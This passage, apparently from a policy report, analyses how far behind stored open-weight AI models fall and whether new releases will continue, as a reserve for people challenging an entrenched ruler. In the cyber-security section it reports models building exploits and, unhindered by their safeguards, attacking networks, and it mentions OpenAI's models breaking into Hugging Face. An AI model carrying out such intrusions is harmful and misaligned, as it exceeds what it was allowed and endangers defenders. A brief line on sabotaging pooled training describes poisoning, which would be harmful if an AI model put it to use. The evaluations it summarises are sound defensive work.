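After a couple of years, a model's lag at release makes little difference to how far behind a stored copy is. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and a copy downloaded that week was about 27 months behind by December 2026. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, but a copy from that month was about 31 months behind by the same date.

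### How far behind new open models are

Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by this method. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model when it came out on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

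Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Its researchers combined many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous, and when they required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag was six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to go from the first to the second, which also suggests that four months is a low estimate.

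Another approach uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI models can do on their own. METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need for it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models reach a given horizon 4.4 months after closed ones.

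The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, arrived at a much longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, in mathematics, science, abstract reasoning, software engineering and cyber security. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. It gives each model a capability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using the formula

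chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI converted capabilities to a scale on which every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 12 times as high.

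### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. CAISI also found V4 close to GPT-5.5 on public tests. V4 scored 97 per cent on competition mathematics problems and 90 per cent on PhD-level science questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 100 and 96. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

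Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can adjust its training to raise scores on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern in 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Epoch AI also warns that such training may make its estimate too low. CAISI belongs to the department that considered restricting Chinese models, so its motives deserve some suspicion, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. The private tests are probably the better guide for challengers, since their tasks won't be in anyone's training data.

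The lag also varies by field. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber security, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) before publishing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The model's lag of 64 days on general tests is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against a skilled attacker.

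All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An entrencher who controlled such a company could use those private models too. If the company had used a model internally for four months before releasing it, an open model that matched it three months after release would be seven months behind.

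Even an accurate measure of the lag doesn't predict when open models will reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long open developers would need to reach that score.

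Forecasts that the lag will disappear have done badly so far. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a straight line through two years of shrinking lags that reached zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, though with a different index. In Mozilla's fit, open models are also improving faster, with their time horizon doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the closed rate may already be out of date.

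Leads can also change within weeks. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

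### The arithmetic of a frozen copy

Suppose that the length of task a frontier model can do keeps doubling at a steady rate. Then

factor by which a copy is behind = 2^(months behind ÷ months per doubling)

With Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one can, for example 12 hours compared with 7. A copy that is 24 months behind has missed more than four doublings, so the gap is a factor of about 21. If the doubling time is half as long, the gap is a factor of about 420.

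Other estimates fall between these or below them. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts the figure for recent models at about 3.5 months. The table starts with a frontier model that can do 12-hour tasks and shows what its successors could do two years later.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 24 months | Task length after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
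| 7 months | METR's original estimate | 11-fold | 130 hours, or three working weeks |
| 5.5 months | Mozilla's fit | 21-fold | 250 hours, or six working weeks |
| 3.5 months | Recent models | 116-fold | 1,400 hours, or eight working months |
| 2.75 months | Half of Mozilla's figure | 420-fold | 5,100 hours, or two and a half working years |

If releases stopped today, the best open copy would already be behind, which would raise the 21 and 420 to about 36 and 740 after two years. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Progress may not be steady, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and a model that can do tasks 21 times as long is not necessarily 21 times as useful.

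### METR's finding about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a reason to consider the faster case. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

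Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that in the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power spent on training did not explain the change.

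METR measured scores on an index, so halving the doubling time to 2.75 months assumes that task length rises with those scores. Mozilla's figure of 5.5 months may also already include some of the acceleration, since its data run at least to February 2026.

The estimate is very uncertain. Different ways of analysing the data gave an acceleration of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. These differences become huge over two years because progress compounds. Starting from Mozilla's 5.5 months, a copy 24 months behind would be 28 times behind with an acceleration of 1.1, about 69 times behind with 1.4, and about 6,400 times behind with 2.9. None of these numbers is reliable enough to plan around, though even the lowest is worse than the 21 times in the steady case.

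Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still believe that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. People who keep a stored copy as a reserve might therefore learn late that it was falling behind faster than they thought.

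### What an old copy can still do

A copy that is 420 times behind can still do everything it could before. Mozilla points out that for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, either an open or a closed model is good enough. Someone with a three-hour task gains little from a model that can work for two years, except perhaps speed and fewer mistakes.

The most obvious weakness of an old model is that its weights contain nothing about events after its training. For many purposes, the user can easily fix this by putting new documents into the prompt. A model from 2025 can explain a decree from 2028 if the prompt includes the text. It can also use new tools, such as a search program, a current database or a calculator, if someone writes a short description of how to call them. Fine-tuning can add a new dialect or the house style of an underground newspaper, although this takes more skill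 and hardware.

This works less well when the documents are very long. In one test, the model has to find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, which is longer than *War and Peace*. According to Mozilla, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, found 89 per cent of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41 per cent. A journalist using an old copy to search a large leak would have to feed in the files in smaller batches, and might miss a connection between documents in different batches.

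People can also get more out of an old copy by checking its work. If it succeeds half the time at a seven-hour task, it has about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. Suppose that a 250-hour project, the kind a frontier model could do after two years at Mozilla's rate, divides into 36 pieces of about seven hours each. Without checks, the old copy has about a one in 69 billion chance of getting all 36 right. With a reliable check after each piece and a fresh attempt after each failure, it would need 72 attempts on average to finish the project. Real projects rarely divide this neatly, and the method only works if checking is much easier than doing the work. Programmers can often check a program by running it, but lawyers have no equivalent test for a legal argument.

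Most things that challengers would want to do have parts that survive obsolescence and parts that don't.

| Activity | What an old copy can keep doing | Where a newer model has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating corruption | Translating, sorting and summarising leaked files | Making forged records that the old copy can't detect |
| Publishing | Drafting, editing and translating articles | Identifying anonymous authors and flooding readers with rival material |
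| Organising a strike | Working out rotas, food supplies and budgets | Predicting the strike from phone and payment records |
| Medical care | Suggesting diagnoses for known illnesses | Little, unless someone has designed a new disease |
| Protecting computers | Reading logs and applying known fixes | Finding flaws that nobody has fixed yet |

The uses in the first column are valuable. Strikes have failed because the food ran out, and a small newspaper may not be able to afford a translator. These uses help people live and organise under an entrencher's rule, but they don't by themselves give challengers the means to defeat its police or army.

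### Losing a contest by a few months

The best evidence comes from cyber security, where it suggests that even a short lag can be decisive. The British and American testing offices, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, ideally one that could run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models achieved that for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

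The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, and the best closed models got through 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

On general tests, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind. Even a factor of 1.7 in task length can matter, because an attack usually fails completely if one step fails. A small difference in skill can therefore separate a model that never succeeds from one that often does. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do but a government in control of the developer could.

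The same tests showed that Kimi K3 can break into small, poorly defended networks by itself once it has a way in, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. A stored copy would remain useful for such attacks as long as these networks existed. But the simulated network in the tests had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a ministry with a newer model could find and close the same holes first. Opposition parties and local newspapers also tend to have small, poorly defended networks, so the same ability could be used against them.

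After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2 to work out what had happened. Reading the logs was an absolute use, meaning that an open model could do it well enough despite being weaker than the attackers. Hugging Face had already lost the contest to keep the attackers out. Delangue, its chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The AI risk specialist Henry Papadatos says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

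Challengers can sometimes avoid the contest. They can keep the copy on a computer that never goes online, which protects it from most remote attacks, and carry messages by hand. Friends abroad with newer models can find flaws in the challengers' software and send corrections, which an old copy can install even though it could never have written them. Each of these measures has drawbacks, though, and a movement that stays offline will struggle to reach the public.

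The entrencher's own AI matters as much as the age of the copy. The ruler of a mid-sized country may be running a downloaded model himself, perhaps the same one as his opponents. If foreign developers stopped selling to him when open releases ended, both sides' models would be equally old. The US government, by contrast, could probably use models that only their developers had seen.

### If AI improves AI inside one company

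METR's finding raises the possibility that progress will keep accelerating. Better models help researchers build even better ones, which help them more. A company that keeps its newest models to itself would get most of the benefit.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers to double the company's pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on methods that get more out of that computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress in methods rises only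 with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

Even a weak feedback loop of this kind can make a frozen copy fall behind much faster. Suppose the length of task that new models can complete first doubles in 5.5 months, and each further doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. After 24 months, the copy is about 43 times behind, compared with 21 times if the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling takes 20 per cent less time, the copy is about 600 times behind. In this case, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within 28 months, which is impossible, so something would have to slow progress first, perhaps the supply of chips or the time that experiments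 take. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

The lag between new open models and the public frontier might not reveal how far ahead a company's private models are. If the company released its best models promptly, other developers could study them and train on their output, and open models might stay a few months behind. If it released only weaker versions, open models could remain three months behind the public frontier while the company's private models moved years ahead. Open developers could also use AI to speed up their research, but they would be using weaker models and would usually have fewer chips.

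An entrencher with a vastly better model and plenty of hardware could also turn more of the absolute uses into contests. For example, it might identify which of a million households was running a model by comparing small changes in their electricity use. Whether it bothered would depend on how much it feared the user. It would probably leave a country doctor with an old copy alone, but it might pursue an investigative journalist.

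## Whether developers will keep publishing new models

The owner of an old copy can catch up by downloading a newer model, if someone has published one. Stopping new releases is much easier than collecting old copies, because unpublished weights are still on the developer's own servers. The developer can choose to keep them there, or a government can order it to. The future supply therefore depends on why a few companies give away something so expensive, and on who can give those companies orders.

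### Meta's changes of policy

When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote an essay giving political reasons and a commercial one for releasing models openly. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. The next family, Llama 4, disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta never published Behemoth, the largest version it had previewed. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence would require Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

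Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 with closed weights. Only outside developers selected for a private preview could use it, which made it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, according to Fortune (2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

*Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that on 10 August Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. On the same day it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a personal computer, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Zuckerberg explained the change in a 6,500-word essay. According to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), he warned against letting a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he sees the biggest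 risk as one government or entity having too much power over the technology. This is much closer to the reserve argument than his 2024 essay was.

Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta also had self-interested reasons, namely to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument for government support. Patience describes the release as a way to get Meta's models onto hardware that Meta doesn't control.

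Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, which it sells through its own service and keeps closed. Three days later, it kept its August promise by releasing Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion weights. Two Mac Studios can run it, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). Two with 512 gigabytes of memory each would cost about $44,600 in total.

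Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta published a model that it had already replaced twice. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Shortly before, Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

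Meta now sells access to models, so the commercial reason Zuckerberg gave in 2024 for publishing them openly no longer holds. Meta still tends to publish models it has superseded. It loses little by doing so, but it could stop at any time, as it did in April. Muse Spark Open didn't improve on the best open models, since Lambert places it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but it added a strong supplier outside China. Before Meta's release and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. Lambert has also found that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, which would put more copies in Western hands.

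### What Alibaba publishes and what it sells

Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has usually withheld its strongest ones. In January 2025 it offered Qwen2.5-Max only through its own service. It did the same that September with Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion weights. Anyone could download other Qwen3 models, the largest of which was a programming model with 480 billion weights. In February 2026 Alibaba published a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights. By the spring it was selling Qwen3.6-Plus through its service and publishing smaller models from the same generation, including the 35-billion-weight model that runs on a good laptop.

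Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes openness as part of Alibaba's plan to combine its models, chips and cloud services. A programmer who builds a product on a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it, or pay for a Max model when the free one isn't good enough. This works best if the free models are good but the paid ones are noticeably better.

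Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its largest models makes little difference to people with a laptop, who couldn't run a trillion-weight model anyway. It matters more to foreign hosts and universities, which could run those models for other people if they had the weights. Alibaba is also free to move the line between what it publishes and what it withholds. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson noticed that the company was increasingly releasing models first, or only, through its service, and worried that within a year most of the best open developers might stop publishing. Since then, Meta has returned and the number of suppliers has grown.

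Some Chinese companies have moved toward publishing their models. The head of the search company Baidu had publicly argued against open source, but the company later published its Ernie 4.5 models. After DeepSeek-R1's success, companies that had only built apps, such as the food-delivery firm Meituan, began training and releasing their own models.

### Newer suppliers and their licences

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes it as Amazon's first open model developed in-house, with 1.1 trillion weights. Amazon (2026) said that customers wanted control over their AI, and compared Ergo with seven other current open-weight models from developers in the United States, China and France. Ergo works best on Amazon's own chips, so Amazon can give the model away and still earn money from the people who run it.

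Nvidia, which also gains from chip sales, publishes its Nemotron models with much but not all of their training data. Moonshot and Z.ai sell subscriptions and access to their models, and publishing the weights wins them users abroad who might not otherwise trust a small Chinese company. OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open models includes gpt-oss but no successor.

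Moonshot and Z.ai have the least other income to rely on when hosts run their models without paying them and compete with their own services. Several developers now use their licences to reserve a share of the hosting business.

| Model | Companies affected | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with more than $20 million in revenue | A separate agreement with Moonshot |
| Muse Spark Open | Those earning more than $20 million a month | A separate licence from Meta |
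| MiniMax M3, from the Chinese developer MiniMax | Those earning more than $20 million a year | A separate agreement with MiniMax |
| GLM-5.3 | Those earning more than $10 billion | A security review |

This is a recent change for Moonshot and Z.ai. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2.6 required companies above a similar threshold only to display the model's name, and GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT licence. Ergo also has its own licence. Muse Spark Open's conditions also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether another developer may train on that output. Lambert expects many users to ignore such terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

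Revenue limits may help the reserve if they fund the next model. But they also require a large host to get the developer's signature before offering the model, and a government could order the developer to refuse. People running the model for themselves would be unaffected, but a resistance movement that relied on a large foreign host might lose access.

### How far open models depend on closed ones

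Some of the skill in open models may come from closed ones, through distillation. A developer writes a large number of questions, collects a stronger model's answers and discards the ones that are wrong. It then fine-tunes its own model, called the student, to predict the answers of the stronger model, the teacher, one token at a time. For each token, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

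If the student gives the teacher's token a 10 per cent chance, the loss is 2.3, and at 90 per cent it is 0.1. Training the student to reduce this loss over millions of answers teaches it to work through problems as the teacher does. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers, which helps with tasks such as writing, where a computer can't check the result automatically.

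In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee. In July, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 and had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

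DeepSeek had already told reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that R1's underlying model was trained on a large amount of web text, which includes text written by other AI systems. China's embassy in Washington has called the American accusations baseless.

Judging by Anthropic's numbers, distillation was more important to some companies than to others. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, or about 0.002 per cent of the 14.8 trillion used to train the model underlying R1. But fine-tuning needs far less data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its smaller versions of R1. MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times that number, and DeepSeek's is less than a fifth of it.

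The dates cast doubt on the accusation about Fable. Fable was available to the public for three days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Training a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes much longer than that. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training, though those stages can still greatly affect how well a model writes programs or carries out long tasks.

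American developers have responded by closing suspicious accounts, looking for patterns in users' questions, and hiding most of their models' reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. Anthropic's short-lived policy of silently giving worse answers to suspected competitors had the same purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic also lobbied the US government for help, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The Trump administration promised to act against Chinese companies that distil American models. In April, a House committee unanimously backed a bill to identify such companies and allow sanctions against them.

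Zuckerberg opposes these restrictions and argues that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe". Meta had just trained Glimmer by distillation from Muse Spark, but it owned both models, so it needed no permission.

If closed developers cut off access completely, open models would probably improve more slowly, but they wouldn't stop improving. The best evidence is R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. DeepSeek gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. This method works where software can check an answer, so developers without a closed model to learn from would struggle most with tasks such as legal advice and research, where somebody has to judge quality. They would have to pay human experts to do that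 until their own models were good enough.

Open developers could also use one another's models to train their own, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits. But if an entrencher kept the leading American companies' best models private, open developers would have no stronger models than one another's to train with.

### Government control over new releases

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to export 26 of the technologies and could not export the other 14. The bans would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, vital infrastructure or central government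 work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

China's draft export controls would apply when companies deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, but not when users access a model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out.

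These terms are fairly generous to business customers, but they could restrict the releases that the reserve depends on. Online access, which Beijing can cut off at any time, would stay free of controls, while a release of weights, which nobody can reverse, might need a licence. The exemption for public technology covers the copies of Qwen and DeepSeek already spread around the world, which Beijing couldn't collect anyway. But a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so the exemption wouldn't cover its first release if the model contained restricted technology that no paper or earlier release had disclosed.

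The exemption will also last only as long as Beijing wants it. The ministries can revise their list without a new law, and did so in 2020 to add recommendation algorithms while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok. China now gains customers and influence when foreigners build on its models. This incentive would weaken if Chinese models took the lead, or if the government came to see them mainly as weapons. So far, Chinese developers have kept publishing models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

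The US government could stop American releases with the kind of letter it sent to Anthropic, if the letter arrived before publication. Its main tool against Chinese developers is restricting their supply of chips. The GB300 chips that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand are too advanced for American companies to sell to China legally. Better enforcement of export controls would delay or weaken new Chinese models.

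The EU's AI Act is milder. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The best open models are trained with enough computation to lose the exemption, which gives their developers one more reason to keep new models closed.

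Counting companies exaggerates the security of the supply, because a government could stop all the releases in its country at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of giving up open releases within two years. The chance that all eight would stop is about 0.4 per cent. If the American and Chinese governments each have an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping all releases in their country, the chance that both would do so is 4 per cent, or ten times as high. France's Mistral would be outside both governments' direct control, though it buys American chips. Alderson mentions that Beijing could also reduce the number of suppliers by merging its AI companies into one or two, as it did with its train manufacturers.

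The ruler of a mid-sized country could not stop foreign developers from publishing, so his opponents would keep getting new models from abroad. Opponents of someone entrenching himself in power in the United States would depend heavily on whether Beijing let Chinese companies publish. An actor with worldwide reach could stop every company from publishing, and challengers would then have to improve the existing models themselves.

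### Fine-tuning old models

Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to improve an old model. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 512 gigabytes for a 32-billion-weight model, because the computer also stores the current corrections to the weights and running averages of earlier ones. Training only a small adapter file takes much less memory. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

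With more hardware, fine-tuning can improve a model a great deal. Anysphere built its Composer 2 programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and one of its employees said that only about a quarter of the total computing power had gone into the original model. Most challengers couldn't afford that much additional training. Fine-tuning also works best for particular skills with plenty of good examples or an automatic check. It could make an old model much better at finding errors in accounts, but the model would be unlikely to match a new generation in everything at once.

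### Fully open models

Few developers publish everything needed to train a new model from scratch. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Projects that do publish everything include Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers, and Ai2's Olmo.

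Ai2 trained the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Training took under two months on roughly 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. A friendly foreign university could repeat that, and could also use better training methods or replace some of the data with newer text that covers recent events. At about four bytes per token, the text would take up roughly 22 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Challengers could hide the complete recipe as easily as they could hide a model, though they would still need a data centre to use it.

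Fully open models are well behind the best open-weight ones. Even Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which comes with only part of its data, scored 4.1 out of 100 on Amazon's private test of software engineering, while Ergo scored 65.4. Amazon designed the test and was promoting its own model, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Ai2 also depends on a few backers. In 2025 it won $152 million for open models from Nvidia and the National Science Foundation. The foundation, which supplied about half, is part of the US government.

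### Training pooled over the internet

Volunteers without a data centre could try to train a model together over the internet, but communication would be slow. In a data centre, chips training copies of the same model exchange corrections to its weights after every step, and a run has many thousands of steps. For a model with 72 billion weights, the corrections take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them once over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three hours.

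In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that participants could train separately for 500 steps before combining their changes, with little loss of quality. This reduces the traffic between them 500-fold. Later projects reduced it further by sending only the largest changes and rounding them heavily. The company Prime Intellect used such methods in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents.

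The largest pooled run with published details appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026. The computing power that goes into training a model is roughly

calculations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For Covenant-72B, which was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, this gives 4.8 × 10²³ calculations. The table compares that total with those of other runs. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI.

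| Model | How the developer trained it | Weights | Training tokens | Calculations (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Pooled over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.06 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Pooled over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.48 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | One data centre | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Public supercomputer | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 |
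| Grok 4 (2025) | Private data centre | Not published | Not published | About 500 |

Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computing power as Covenant-72B, and the frontier runs of 2026 are probably larger. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that pooled runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, pooled runs would take five years to close a 1,000-fold gap. But early growth is easier, because a project can go from a few machines to a few hundred without finding many new volunteers.

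Gaming computers would make slow progress. If an RTX 4090 does useful work at a fifth of its peak speed, about 33 trillion calculations a second, matching the computation used to train Covenant-72B within a year would take 460 of these cards, and matching Grok 4's would take about 480,000. The real numbers would be higher because a 72-billion-weight model doesn't fit in one card's memory, so the volunteers would have to divide it between them. Covenant's participants avoided this problem by using servers full of data-centre chips.

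Pooled training would also be hard to keep secret, because participants have to find one another and exchange large files for months. A government could watch for the traffic, or join under a false name and submit changes that damage the model. Covenant's organisers tested each participant's contribution and rejected those that didn't help, which catches crude sabotage but might miss a small change designed to do harm much later.

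## What open release gives to governments seeking permanent power

Every model that developers publish is also available to governments seeking permanent power. The fifth premise of the reserve argument is that publication nevertheless helps their challengers more. That depends on what the government would have had without the published model. A free download adds little for a government that already has a better private model, but it may add a great deal for one that can neither train a good model nor find anyone willing to supply one.

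### No supplier to refuse

A government that uses a closed model needs the developer's continuing consent. The developer can forbid some uses in the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor for misuse and close the account. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei has argued that developers lose these powers when they release weights, because they can't revoke access or update a model's safeguards afterwards.

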